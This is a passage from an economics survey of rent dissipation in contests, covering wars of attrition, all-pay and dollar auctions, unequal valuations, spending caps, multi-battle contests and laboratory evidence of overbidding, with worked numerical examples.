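When values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, Q(t) is 100t and the bid is 50p², the same as the rule above. When both bidders are certain to value the prize at 100, Q(t) is always 100 and the bid is 100p. The rank is then just a random number, unrelated to the bidder's value. Since every rank is equally likely, so is every bid between 0 and 100, which is the mixed equilibrium.

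Between these cases, dissipation rises as the possible values get closer together. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 100, the formula gives expected spending of 93.3, against an expected value to the winner of 96.7. The dissipation rate is 97%, compared with 50% when values run from 0 to 100. A bidder that values the prize at 90 still bids nothing, because its rival almost certainly values it more. With even a small amount of private information, bidders no longer need to randomise deliberately, and total spending barely falls.

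Private budgets can have the same effect as private values. Baye and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Che and Gale, in which rivals have limited budgets and do not know each other's. Each rival makes a definite bid, but the bidding follows the same pattern as in the mixed equilibrium. The model can therefore describe lobbyists who choose their spending without randomizing, as long as their rivals cannot predict it.

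Full dissipation also requires equally strong bidders. If everyone knows that one of two bidders values the prize more, the stronger one keeps a profit. When values are private, Ding shows that weakening one of two otherwise identical bidders always lowers expected total spending. Making one slightly stronger can raise or lower it, because the higher value encourages spending but the inequality discourages it.

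## Wars of attrition: full dissipation, or a rival who gives up at once

In a war of attrition, unlike an all-pay auction, the winner stops paying as soon as its last opponent leaves. With two rivals, the winner therefore pays the same amount as the loser, no matter how much longer it would have stayed.

Maynard Smith introduced the game in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to study displays, which are contests without serious fighting in which the animal that continues longer wins. Both animals lose time and energy while the display lasts. The prize, like an economist's rent, is only what the winner gains over the loser, since a bird that loses a contest for a territory, for example, can still breed somewhere worse.

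Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, analysed a more general version. They mainly assumed that a rival who is going to give up does better to do so early, and that at any moment each rival does better if the other gives up first.

### When it is worth staying another day

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them, and each pays c per day to stay in. Over a short time dt, staying costs c dt. If the opponent quits at rate λ, the chance that it leaves during that time is λ dt, so staying adds λV dt to expected winnings. As in the all-pay auction, a rival randomises only if its options are equally good, which here requires λV = c, or

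λ = c/V

The rate at which each rival quits stays the same however long the contest has lasted, because quitting does not recover what a rival has already spent. If the prize is 100 and each day costs 1, each rival has a 1% chance of quitting on any day. On day 200, as on day 1, staying one more day costs 1 and brings a 1% chance of winning 100.

The contest ends when either rival quits, which happens at rate 2c/V. On average, therefore,

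- it lasts V/(2c)
- the two rivals together spend 2c × V/(2c) = V

In the example, the contest lasts 50 days on average and costs the rivals an average of 100 in total. Dissipation is full, and each rival's expected profit is zero, the same as if it had left at the start. Doubling the daily cost would halve the average duration and leave the average total cost unchanged.

Extra rivals do not raise the total either. If there are three and one leaves, the other two face a two-rival contest in which each expects zero profit. Nobody gains by paying to wait for that, so one of the three leaves immediately. According to *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (McAfee, 2000), Bulow and Klemperer proved that all but two rivals leave immediately even when their values are private.

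Maynard Smith also showed that the mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare mutant with a different strategy cannot spread. Suppose a few mutants always stay for exactly 40 days. Against the rest of the population they gain zero on average, the same as everyone else. When two mutants meet, each wins half the time and spends 40, for an average gain of 10. An ordinary member of the population gains 34 on average against a mutant, so the mutants die out.

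### How widely the outcomes vary

Average spending is the same as in the all-pay auction, but single contests vary much more:

| Two rivals, prize of 100 | All-pay auction | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 100 | 100 |
| Median total | 100 | 69 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 41 | 100 |
| Contests in which the total exceeds 100 | 50% | 37% |
| Average total in those contests | 133 | 200 |
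| Contests in which the winner alone pays more than 100 | none | 14% |

Half of all wars of attrition in the example end within 35 days. One in ten lasts more than 115 days and costs the pair over 230. After 100 days each rival has spent the full value of the prize, so from then on even the winner makes a loss. Continuing is still rational, because the next day's cost and the chance of winning have not changed. The wide variation in total spending also makes averages less reliable. Over 100 contests, the standard deviation of average total spending is 10, compared with 4 in the all-pay auction.

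A rival should also hide how long it intends to stay. If an animal's display weakened shortly before it retreated, its opponent would know to wait. Maynard Smith therefore predicted displays of constant intensity and widely varying length. He found both in Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. Hidden differences in how much each fish had to gain would also make some contests longer than others, so the varying lengths do not show that the fish were choosing at random.

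### The equilibrium with almost no spending

In another kind of equilibrium, one rival leaves immediately and the other never does. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, calls it efficient because the rivals waste nothing on fighting. The winner keeps the whole 100 and the dissipation rate is zero.

Each plan is a best response to the other. If the first rival will stay for more than 100 days, the second cannot outlast it at a profit, so it does best to leave at once. The first then wins without bearing any cost of staying.

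Nalebuff and Riley (1985) object in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* that if the second rival stayed, the first might no longer want to carry out its threat. Myatt (2005) describes plans that avoid this problem in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*. The second rival intends to quit at every later opportunity too, so the first always has reason to wait a little longer. But this requires the first rival to keep expecting an immediate exit, however many times the second has failed to leave.

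Total spending can also fall anywhere between these extremes. McAfee notes that one rival may quit at the start with some probability, and that both follow the mixed strategy if it does not. If that probability is 40%, expected spending is 60. The dissipation rate therefore depends on what the rivals expect of each other as well as on the value of the prize and the daily cost.

Two rivals cannot both fight until a date on which one of them is certain to give up. Suppose one will definitely leave on day 30. The other will not quit on day 29, so the first would waste that day's spending and should leave earlier. The same argument applies to each earlier date, so the first rival leaves at the start.

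### Conventions based on visible differences

Identical rivals have no way to agree on who should leave. Maynard Smith showed that any difference both can see is enough to settle it, even one that has no effect on how long either could last. Suppose the first to arrive always stays for up to 120 days and the later arrival always leaves at once. An animal that follows this convention against others who do the same is first half the time, so it gains 50 on average. Against the same rivals, an animal that always stays for up to 130 days wins without spending anything half the time and spends 120 to win the other half, for an average gain of 40. An animal that follows the mixed strategy against them gains about 30.

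The convention that the first arrival stays is therefore stable against animals that ignore it, while a population using the mixed strategy is not stable once some members start to follow the convention. The opposite convention, in which the later arrival stays, would be just as stable, so whichever appears first persists. Maynard Smith cites an experiment by Kummer with hamadryas baboons. A male that had spent 15 minutes with a female kept her without a fight when a second male entered. When Kummer let the second male arrive first with another female, that male kept her.

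Nalebuff and Riley extended the analysis to rivals who each know only how much they themselves value the prize. If the two rivals look alike, in one equilibrium both follow the same rule, and a rival who values the prize more stays longer. If they differ visibly, for example in age, there is also a continuous range of equilibria in which one type is more aggressive.

Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and each day costs 1. Under the symmetric rule, a rival with a value of 50 stays for up to 19 days. In one of the unequal equilibria, it stays for up to 50 days if it is the aggressive type and 3 if it is the passive type. The aggressive type wins 83% of contests, and average total spending falls from 33 to 20. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that this could explain pecking orders in which lower-ranking animals occasionally mount a serious challenge.

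Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that the form of the inequality depends on the distribution of possible values, especially near its lower end. For some distributions, equilibria differ only in how aggressive the two sides are relative to each other, as in the example above. For others, they differ in how many rivals on one side give up at the start.

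### Why the lower-value rival lasts longer

If the rivals value the prize differently and both know it, the one who values it less oddly wins more often in the mixed equilibrium. Each must quit at a rate that makes the other willing to stay, so its quitting rate depends on the other's value. Suppose one rival values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, and staying in costs each of them 1 per day. The lower-value rival quits at 1% a day, which is just enough to keep the higher-value rival in, and the higher-value rival quits at 2% a day. The lower-value rival therefore wins two contests out of three.

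Levin finds this strange and suggests that it may be more realistic for the lower-value rival to leave immediately. Myatt quotes Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson making the same suggestion in 1989. A small chance that a rival never quits leads to nearly this result. Nalebuff and Riley's example of such a rival is an animal that becomes enraged and will fight to the death.

Suppose that each rival in the example has a 1% chance of being the kind that never quits. An ordinary rival leaves once it is sure that its opponent is of that kind, so both must become sure on the same day. The higher-value rival quits at a rate of 2% a day, so after 230 days the chance that it is still in has fallen to 1%, and only a rival that never quits would remain. The lower-value rival quits at 1% a day, which would leave a 10% chance that it is still in on that day. This chance falls to the required 1% only if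 the lower-value rival quits at the start with probability 90%. If each rival's chance of being the kind that never quits is 0.1% instead, the probability of quitting at the start rises to 97%.

This equilibrium is unique. When the rivals are equal, neither leaves at the start, and ordinary rivals quit at the same rates as before. The closer the rivals' values are, the smaller the chance of a never-quitting rival must be before the weaker rival almost certainly leaves at the start. If the values are 100 and 90 and that chance is 1%, the weaker rival leaves at the start only 37% of the time.

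McAfee objects that immediate exit does not remove the odd prediction that the higher-value rival is likelier to quit first, which he calls a defect of the theory. Observers see a war of attrition only when nobody left at the start, and the prediction still holds in those contests. He blames the assumption that effort is fixed, which prevents a stronger side from using overwhelming force to drive the other out. In his model, the two sides fight a series of battles along a line and choose their effort in each one. Both spend more as either gets close to losing the war, and the conflict can end in a standoff.

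Myatt found that one rival may quit at once even when rivals' values are private. He adds to the model a small chance that a rival cannot quit, a small charge to the winner for the time it had planned to stay, or a distant deadline. As the effect of that addition becomes negligible, the rival that appears weaker almost always quits immediately, even if its actual value is higher. A rival appears weaker if its possible values are lower, in a sense that depends mainly on the highest ones. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a rival's value tends to make that rival stronger. If appearing strong decides the contest, rivals have reason to spend money on it, and that spending also uses up part of the prize.

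Random changes in the cost of fighting can also rule out the mixed equilibrium. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, consider rivals whose payoffs vary randomly while they fight and who would receive different amounts on leaving. If the rivals' strategies depend only on current conditions, there is no mixed equilibrium, however small the random variation and the difference between the rivals. Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, leave more room for randomising in a related model, but unequal rivals can randomise only at isolated levels of the changing payoff.

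Full dissipation is therefore most plausible when the rivals are nearly equal and have no convention for deciding who should leave. When they clearly differ, the models more often predict a quick exit and little spending.

### How the payment rule affects spending

A war of attrition is equivalent to a sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and the losers pay their own. Rivals bid more than in an all-pay auction because the winner rarely has to pay its full bid. If two rivals' values for the prize are private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, a rival with a value of 80 bids 32 in an all-pay auction but is willing to spend 81 in a war of attrition. At a value of 95, the amounts are 45 and 205. Average total spending is still 33 in both contests, as long as the values are independent and both rivals follow the same strategy.

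Krishna and Morgan showed that when rivals' information is correlated, but not too strongly, they spend at least as much in a war of attrition as in an all-pay auction. A firm whose survey of an oil field is encouraging expects its rival's survey to be encouraging too, and so expects the rival to hold out for longer. This raises what the firm expects to pay if it wins a war of attrition, whereas in an all-pay auction it pays its own bid whatever the rival's survey found. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the correlation between two bidders' values is only about 0.05, yet total spending is about 3% higher in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction.

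### The dollar auction

In 1971 Martin Shubik described a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents and have reached 95 cents and a dollar. The bidder at 95 cents loses that sum by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The other bidder then faces the same choice, so the bids can exceed the value of the prize. Penny auctions, which charge a fee for every bid, create a similar incentive.

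The dollar auction is a war of attrition in steps. Retaking the lead adds 10 cents to what a bidder will have to pay, so a bidder is willing to continue if the other has at least a 10% chance of stopping. If each of two bidders has exactly a 10% chance of stopping whenever it is behind, neither gains by changing its plan. Together they pay 95 cents on average, and the highest bid passes a dollar in 12% of auctions. In another equilibrium, one bidder opens at 5 cents and the other never bids, because it expects the first to answer every bid.

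## Conditions that change how much rivals spend

Most of the totals so far are for rivals who value the prize equally, care only about their average gain, can afford any bid, and compete once, at the same time. Total spending usually falls when one of these conditions fails, but it sometimes rises.

### Unequal valuations

Suppose one rival values the prize at V₁, the other values it at a smaller sum V₂, and both know this. In a lottery contest their equilibrium outlays are in proportion to their valuations, and the total is

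V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)

In an all-pay auction the stronger rival spends V₂/2 on average and the weaker one V₂²/(2V₁), so the total is

(V₂/2)(1 + V₂/V₁)

If the stronger rival values the prize at 100, average spending is as follows:

| Weaker rival's valuation | Lottery: stronger | Lottery: weaker | Lottery: total | All-pay: stronger | All-pay: weaker | All-pay: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
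| 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In an all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, the weaker rival never bids more than 50, so the stronger one can win for certain by bidding 50 and keep a profit of 50. Every other bid it uses must earn the same on average. A bid close to zero can earn 50 only if the weaker rival stays out half the time, so in equilibrium the weaker rival does. Because the weaker rival often stays out, the stronger one can spend less. It wins three contests out of four and pays 25 on average, half of what it would pay against an equal. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used unequal valuations to explain why few contenders take part in political contests and why they spend little relative to the prizes.

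Rivals spend more in total in an all-pay auction than in a lottery when their valuations are nearly equal, but less when they are far apart. Mealem and Nitzan credit this result to Hanming Fang (2002) in *Contest effort*. The two totals are equal when (V₁ + V₂)² = 2V₁², so the lottery draws more spending once V₂/V₁ falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If the valuations are 100 and 10, the weaker bidder in an all-pay auction bids nothing 90% of the time, and the stronger never needs to bid more than 10 and spends 5 on average. In a lottery no sum guarantees victory, so the stronger bidder keeps buying better odds and spends 8.3.

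An organiser who profits from the spending can offset the inequality between rivals. In an all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, counting each unit bid by the weaker rival double raises the average total spent from 37.5 to 75, according to Mealem and Nitzan's formula for the best such handicap. Excluding the strongest rival can also raise spending, which Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the Lobbying Process*, call the exclusion principle. With valuations of 100, 50 and 48, only the top two bid, and they spend an average total of 37.5. Without the strongest, the other two are almost equal and spend 47. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that the principle does not apply to lotteries, where excluding the strongest of these three would cut the total from 39 to 24.

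Kawamori (2020), in *Extractive Contest Design*, proves that if rivals choose fixed sums in equilibrium, no contest rule can make their total spending exceed the highest value any of them places on the prize.

### Inequality in large contests

Adding rivals can cancel the effect of inequality. Cornes and Hartley study rivals who value the prize equally but differ in how effective their spending is. Suppose a unit spent by a strong rival counts as much as two units spent by an ordinary one. If one rival of each type competes in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, each spends 22.2, for a total of 44.4. If at least two strong rivals take part, ordinary rivals spend nothing, however many of them there are. The strong rivals then compete only with each other, on equal terms, and dissipation approaches 100% as their number grows.

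This requires many rivals of the strongest type. If a single strong rival faces many ordinary ones, total spending approaches 75, or only 19 if the strong rival's money goes ten times as far as theirs. A large number of rivals is therefore weak evidence of high dissipation when one of them has an advantage that the others can't copy.

Private information weakens the effect of inequality too. If two all-pay bidders are known to value the prize at 100 and one valuation rises to 101, average total spending falls from 100 to 99.5. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, found that making one of two equal bidders slightly stronger instead raises spending when valuations are private and each bidder's range starts at zero. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Expected total spending is then 33.3. Raising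 the top of one bidder's range to 101 adds about 0.17, half as much as raising both. A weaker bidder who knows that it is weaker stays out more often, but one who knows only the range of the other's valuation always bids something, because the other may value the prize very little.

### Aversion to risk and to losses

A risk-averse rival prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Suppose each of two rivals values an even chance of 100 the same as a sure 38, and that their caution does not depend on their wealth. In a lottery contest for 100 they spend 46 in total instead of 50, and in an all-pay auction they spend 84 on average instead of 100. They spend less because spending only improves the chance of winning, and a cautious rival values that improvement less.

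The result can change if the prize is something other than money. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, assumes that the pain of paying rises faster than the sum paid, and treats this, with some caveats, as risk aversion. How much a bidder enjoys the prize does not depend on the bidder's wealth, as might be true of an honorary title. Suppose that losing 50 hurts only a quarter as much as losing 100, and that neither of two bidders would pay more than 100 to be certain of winning. Moderate bids hurt little, so the two bid 133 in total on average, and with very many bidders the total approaches 200. The bidders still only break even when the pain of paying is weighed against their enjoyment of the prize. When the prize is money, as in most of the examples here, the lower totals are the better guide.

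Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox*, add it to Tullock's contest by counting each unit of gain as a fraction g of a unit of loss. In a lottery contest each of n rivals then spends

gV(n − 1) / (n² − (1 − g)(2n − 1))

The cited experimental evidence puts g, the weight on gains relative to losses, at about one half. With a prize of 100, two rivals then spend 40 in total instead of 50, and ten spend just under 50 instead of 90. The effect is smaller with two rivals because the winner's outlay only reduces its gain, so that outlay also counts for half. In a large contest each rival spends so little that this hardly matters, and total spending falls by nearly half.

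Even with free entry, loss-averse rivals leave half of the prize unspent. Without loss aversion, small entry costs use up whatever the rivals would otherwise have kept. Loss-averse rivals stop entering sooner, and as the entry cost falls towards zero, their total spending, including entry costs, approaches gV for any value of r.

Cornes and Hartley propose an experiment that would separate loss aversion from other explanations. It compares a contest in which the winner takes everything with one in which each rival receives a share of the prize equal to its share of spending. If two rivals compete for 100 and treat gains and losses alike, they should spend 50 in total in both versions. Loss-averse rivals should also spend 50 when the prize is shared, because nobody loses money in equilibrium, but only 40 when the winner takes all.

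### Budgets and caps

A budget limit matters only if the rival would otherwise have spent more than the limit. In a lottery contest for 100, two equal rivals spend 25 each, so a budget of 30 changes nothing. If one rival has only 10, it spends all of it. The other then cuts its spending slightly, to 21.6, and the total falls from 50 to 31.6.

In an all-pay auction, imposing the same spending limit on both rivals can raise total spending. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) considers two lobbyists who value a political prize differently and face a legal cap on spending. Suppose the valuations are 100 and 50. Without a cap they spend 37.5 in total, because the stronger lobbyist can always win by bidding 50 and the weaker one often bids nothing.

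If each bid is now capped at 24, the stronger lobbyist can match a bid of 24 but not beat it. An even chance of winning is worth 25 to the weaker lobbyist, who values the prize at 50, so both bid 24, for a total of 48. The weaker lobbyist gains 1 on average, while the stronger one's expected profit falls from 50 to 26. The lobbyist who values the prize less now wins half the time instead of a quarter of the time, which is a further loss if the valuations reflect the benefit to society.

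With these valuations, a cap between 18.75 and 25 raises average total spending, one between 25 and 50 leaves it unchanged, and one below 18.75 lowers it. Che and Gale point out that the analysis also covers contestants who all have the same limited budget, so poorer rivals can spend more in total than richer ones.

The effect depends on the stronger rival being able to win for certain, and Fang shows that it disappears in a lottery contest. In that contest, the same two lobbyists would spend 22.2 and 11.1 without a cap, a total of 33.3. A cap of 15 limits only the stronger one. The weaker one raises its spending to 12.4, and the total falls to 27.4.

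Che and Gale suggest that a cap could also raise spending in a war of attrition where one side would otherwise give up at once. Vartiainen finds that caps only reduce spending. The two claims are compatible because Vartiainen analyses the mixed equilibrium, in which both sides are already fighting, so a cap only cuts the longest fights short.

A legislature must usually set a cap before it knows who will compete. A cap of 24 raises spending from 37.5 to 48 when two lobbyists value the prize at 100 and 50, but cuts it from 100 to 48 when both value the prize at 100. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, conclude that a lower cap always reduces expected total spending when judged in advance, even though it may raise spending in a particular contest.

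### Moving in turn

Rivals often see what others have already spent. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, solves lottery contests in which identical rivals spend one after another, each knowing the total so far. The usual method starts from the last rival's best reply and works backwards, but the formulas become unmanageable after three moves. Hinnosaar instead asks what the earlier rivals must have spent for the contest to end at a given total, which leaves a single equation to solve. For a prize of 100 the totals are:

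| Rivals | All at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 95.9 |

Five rivals who move in turn spend more in total than 24 who move simultaneously, and 14 who move in turn spend more than 16,000 who move simultaneously. A handful of rivals can therefore dissipate almost the whole prize even when the contest is not an all-pay auction.

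The extra spending comes from early movers trying to discourage later ones. With three rivals, the outlays are 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7. Near these amounts, each additional unit spent by either of the first two leads the last to spend 0.37 units less, so an early mover gets more for its money than it would if everyone moved at once. Total spending still rises because the last rival cuts less than the early movers add. The first mover earns the most, 9.6, but each rival would have earned 11.1 if all three had moved at once.

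With two rivals, the order in which they spend makes no difference. When the first spends 25, spending slightly more or less would barely change how much the second wants to spend, so the first has no reason to choose a different amount.

Hinnosaar concludes that a regulator who wants to limit lobbying should keep outlays hidden until the decision, while a sponsor of research should publish each team's progress. This advice depends on the contest success function. In an all-pay auction between two equal rivals for a prize worth 100, the second bidder can profitably beat any visible bid below 100, and a first bid of 100 leaves no profit. The first bidder may as well bid nothing, and the second then wins with a token bid. The results for lotteries also assume that each rival spends only once.

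### Contests with several battles

Many contests consist of a series of battles, such as the rulings in a long patent dispute or the state votes in an American presidential primary. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each battle is a lottery contest, and the first to win two battles wins it.

If two rivals in a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100 have won one battle each, the last battle is an ordinary contest for the whole prize, in which both spend 25 and expect a profit of 25. Winning the second battle therefore raises the leader's expected profit from 25 to 100, but the trailing rival's only from 0 to 25. The leader spends 14.1 on that battle, the trailing rival spends 4.7, and the leader wins it three times out of four. Both spend 16.4 on the first battle because its winner can expect a much larger profit than its loser. Total spending averages 64, compared with 50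 in a single battle for the same prize.

Adding battles does not bring total spending closer to 100. If the winner needs three victories instead of two, the average total is still 64, because a rival who loses the first two battles almost stops spending, which economists call the discouragement effect.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, link how much rivals spend over a series of battles to a property called exchangeability. A contest is exchangeable if two sequences of results that differ only in their order leave the rivals in the same position. In a best-of-five series, for example, a rival with two wins and one defeat is in the same position whether the defeat came in the first battle or the third. An early victory therefore never loses its value, and a lead can grow until the other side gives up. A tug-of-war, in which the winner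 must get a fixed number of victories ahead, is also exchangeable. Deng and colleagues prove that in both kinds of contest total spending stays below a fixed level that is less than the value of the prize, however long the contest may last. Their main results are for two rivals and battles in which r is at most 1.

Spending is higher if a single defeat wipes out a lead. Suppose the prize goes to the first rival to win a set number of battles in a row. For a prize of 100, total spending averages 50 when one victory is enough, about 68 when the winner needs two in a row and about 78 when it needs three. As the required run gets longer, dissipation approaches 100%. A leader one victory short of the prize still has to spend, because a defeat would erase its run and the other side always has a chance of winning.

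Deng and colleagues prove a general condition that is both necessary and sufficient for rivals to spend nearly the whole prize. Each rival must be almost certain to find itself, at some point before the end, in a position worth next to nothing. They call this transient dominance because neither side's lead is likely to last. A rival that is almost sure to reach such a position can expect almost no profit at the start, and when this is true of both, their spending must use up nearly the whole prize. A tug-of-war that may return to its starting point after any battle meets the condition if the lead needed to win is large enough.

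One application of the idea is the iterated incumbency contest, a model of two firms in a changing market. A coin toss decides which firm starts as the incumbent. In each round, technology or tastes may change, and if they do, the firms fight for the incumbent's position. To take it, the challenger must win several battles before the incumbent wins one. The incumbent after the last round wins the prize.

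Suppose the challenger needs two victories and the firms fight in every round. With one round and a prize of 100, they spend only 31, because the incumbent's advantage leaves the challenger little hope. With five rounds they spend 80, and with very many they spend 91. If the challenger needs three victories, the total for very many rounds is over 99. Over many rounds the firms almost certainly change places, so the incumbent keeps spending to avoid becoming the challenger, and the challenger keeps spending to gain the incumbent's advantage. Deng and colleagues offer Kodak's loss of its lead when photography became digital as one illustration, though they do not estimate what any firm spent.

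### Agreements to share the prize

Rivals could avoid this spending by dividing the prize. Two equal rivals in a lottery contest for 100 each expect a profit of 25, so both would be better off taking 50 without a contest. But if one keeps to the agreement and spends nothing, the other can win the whole 100 by spending a tiny amount. The agreement therefore needs a court or some other authority to enforce it, or the prospect of future contests between the rivals.

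Suppose the same rivals may meet again over another prize of 100, and neither would share again after a betrayal. A rival that breaks the agreement gains an extra 50 now but earns 25 instead of 50 in every later contest. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if, after each contest, the chance of another is at least two thirds. In an all-pay auction, the later contests would yield no profit, so breaking the agreement loses more and a chance of one half is enough to sustain it.

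Rivals who overestimate their own strength may be unable to agree on how to split a prize. For example, two rivals might each believe they have a 60% chance of winning a fight over a prize worth 100. If fighting would destroy 10 of the 100, each expects 54 from a fight, so no split can satisfy both. If fighting would destroy 40, each expects only 36, which leaves room for a deal.

Rivals who settle may still spend as much on arms as rivals who expect to fight. A rival can demand more in negotiations if it would do better in a fight, so it still has a reason to pay for weapons or lawyers. Suppose again that fighting would destroy 40, that a rival's chance of winning equals its share of all arms, and that the two settle by giving each what it could expect from a fight plus half of the 40 they save. Each then buys arms worth 15, and they divide the prize equally without fighting. They would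 have spent the same total of 30 on arms if they had expected to fight, so the settlement saves only the 40 that fighting would have destroyed.

An unarmed rival facing one with 15 in arms would receive only 20 in the settlement, less than the 35 it keeps after paying for its own arms. To save the 30 spent on arms as well, the rivals would have to agree on equal shares before either armed, and each would have to be able to check that the other had not armed. Otherwise, if one stayed unarmed, the other could secretly buy a token quantity of arms and demand 80.

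## Laboratory contests between people

In a typical contest experiment, volunteers at computers each receive an endowment of experimental money. In each round they decide how much to spend on winning a known prize, and they keep whatever they don't spend. The computer uses the contest success function to determine the winner, then starts the next round, often with new opponents. At the end the experimenter converts the earnings into cash.

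The experimenter sets the prize and the rule for winning it and sees what the losers spent, so we can compare the observed dissipation rate directly with the predicted one. Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment on a lottery contest in 1989. Pairs of subjects competed for $8, and the equilibrium prediction was that each would spend $2. They spent $2.24 each on average, so dissipation was 56% rather than the predicted 50%. Most later experiments found a much larger gap.

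### How much people overbid in lottery contests

In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) collected 30 studies of lottery contests between equal rivals. Subjects significantly overbid in 28 of them, by 10% to 256%. The median overbidding rate was 72%, which would mean a dissipation rate of 86% with two rivals and 129% with four.

The survey lists average spending per person for 39 groups of subjects. Multiplying each average by the number of rivals and dividing by the prize gives these dissipation rates:

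| Rivals | Averages listed | Predicted | Median observed | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 50% | 75% | 51% and 103% |
| 3 | 5 | 67% | 111% | 97% and 121% |
| 4 | 13 | 75% | 143% | 52% and 180% |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 80% to 90% | 285% | 266% and 293% |

Pairs of rivals usually spend more in total than the equilibrium prediction, but no more than the prize is worth. Groups of four usually spend more than the prize is worth, so on average their members would have earned more by spending nothing. This cannot happen in any equilibrium of the standard model.

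In a rank-order tournament, the prize goes to the best performance, which depends on effort and luck. People generally overbid less in these tournaments than in lottery contests or all-pay auctions, according to *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014), as cited in *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024).

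The effect of group size is clearest in an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*. Subjects had 1,200 to spend on a prize of 1,000 and competed in groups of two, four or nine. Sheremeta's survey gives these averages:

| Rivals | Each should spend | Each spent | Predicted total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 500 | 650 |
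| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 750 | 1,208 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 889 | 2,934 |

In theory, each rival spends less as the group grows. Lim and colleagues found that subjects spent about the same whether they had one opponent or eight, so total spending grew almost in proportion to group size. Groups of nine spent nearly three times the value of the prize. People in smaller groups were also more likely to adjust their spending in the direction that raised their earnings.

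Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in a comment also called *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, re-analysed Sheremeta's 39 averages. In their main model, each additional rival adds about 21 percentage points to the overbidding rate. People who play only once overbid by about 45 points more than people who play repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that experience reduces overbidding. Facing the same opponents every time makes no detectable difference, so there is little sign that subjects learn to collude. Chowdhury and Marini caution that they could not give larger experiments more weight, because the data lacked sample sizes and standard errors. All the experiments also took place in five Western countries.

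### All-pay auctions

In theory, equal bidders in an all-pay auction for a prize of known value together spend the prize's full value on average, however many of them there are. Any overbidding on average is therefore also overdissipation. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, had groups of 4, 8 and 12 people bid for the same kind of prize over ten rounds. The bidders overbid drastically, so the auctioneer's takings far exceeded the value of the prize. In the early rounds, the takings also depended strongly on the number of bidders, contrary to the theory.

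People overbid much less in all-pay auctions when there are only two bidders. In a 1998 study, Potters, de Vries and van Winden ran both kinds of contest with pairs of subjects over 30 rounds. Subjects overbid in the lottery contest but not significantly in the all-pay auction. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from this and later work that people overbid in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but not necessarily with two. One reason may be that two bidders should each bid half the prize on average, whereas twelve should each bid only a twelfth. A bidder in the larger group therefore has far more room to bid too much than too little.

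Individual bids differ from the prediction even when average spending is close to it. In theory, two bidders competing for a prize of 100 should choose every amount between 0 and 100 equally often. Ernst and Thöni (2013), in *Bimodal bidding in experimental all-pay auctions*, studied groups of two and three and found that people varied their bids, as the theory predicts, but favoured very low and very high amounts, and few chose amounts in the middle.

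They show that this pattern is an equilibrium for people who are cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss, as prospect theory in psychology assumes. For example, suppose that the pleasure of a gain and the pain of a loss both grow with the square root of the sum. Gaining 100 is then only twice as pleasant as gaining 25. For two such bidders, the probability that a bid is x or less changes from x/100 to

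F(x) = √x / (√x + √(100 − x))

A quarter of bids are now below 10 and a quarter are above 90, compared with a tenth at each end in the standard equilibrium. The average bid is still 50, so the two bidders spend 100 in total. Bids can therefore cluster at the extremes without bidders spending too much overall.

Müller and Schotter reported a related pattern among bidders with private costs. Those with high costs bid too little or dropped out, while those with low costs bid too much. Later evidence is weaker. In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) looked for a sudden drop in each person's bids as that person's costs rose. In their own all-pay auctions, only slightly more than half of the subjects showed a drop, and almost as many showed an upward jump.

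### Wars of attrition: less fighting than predicted

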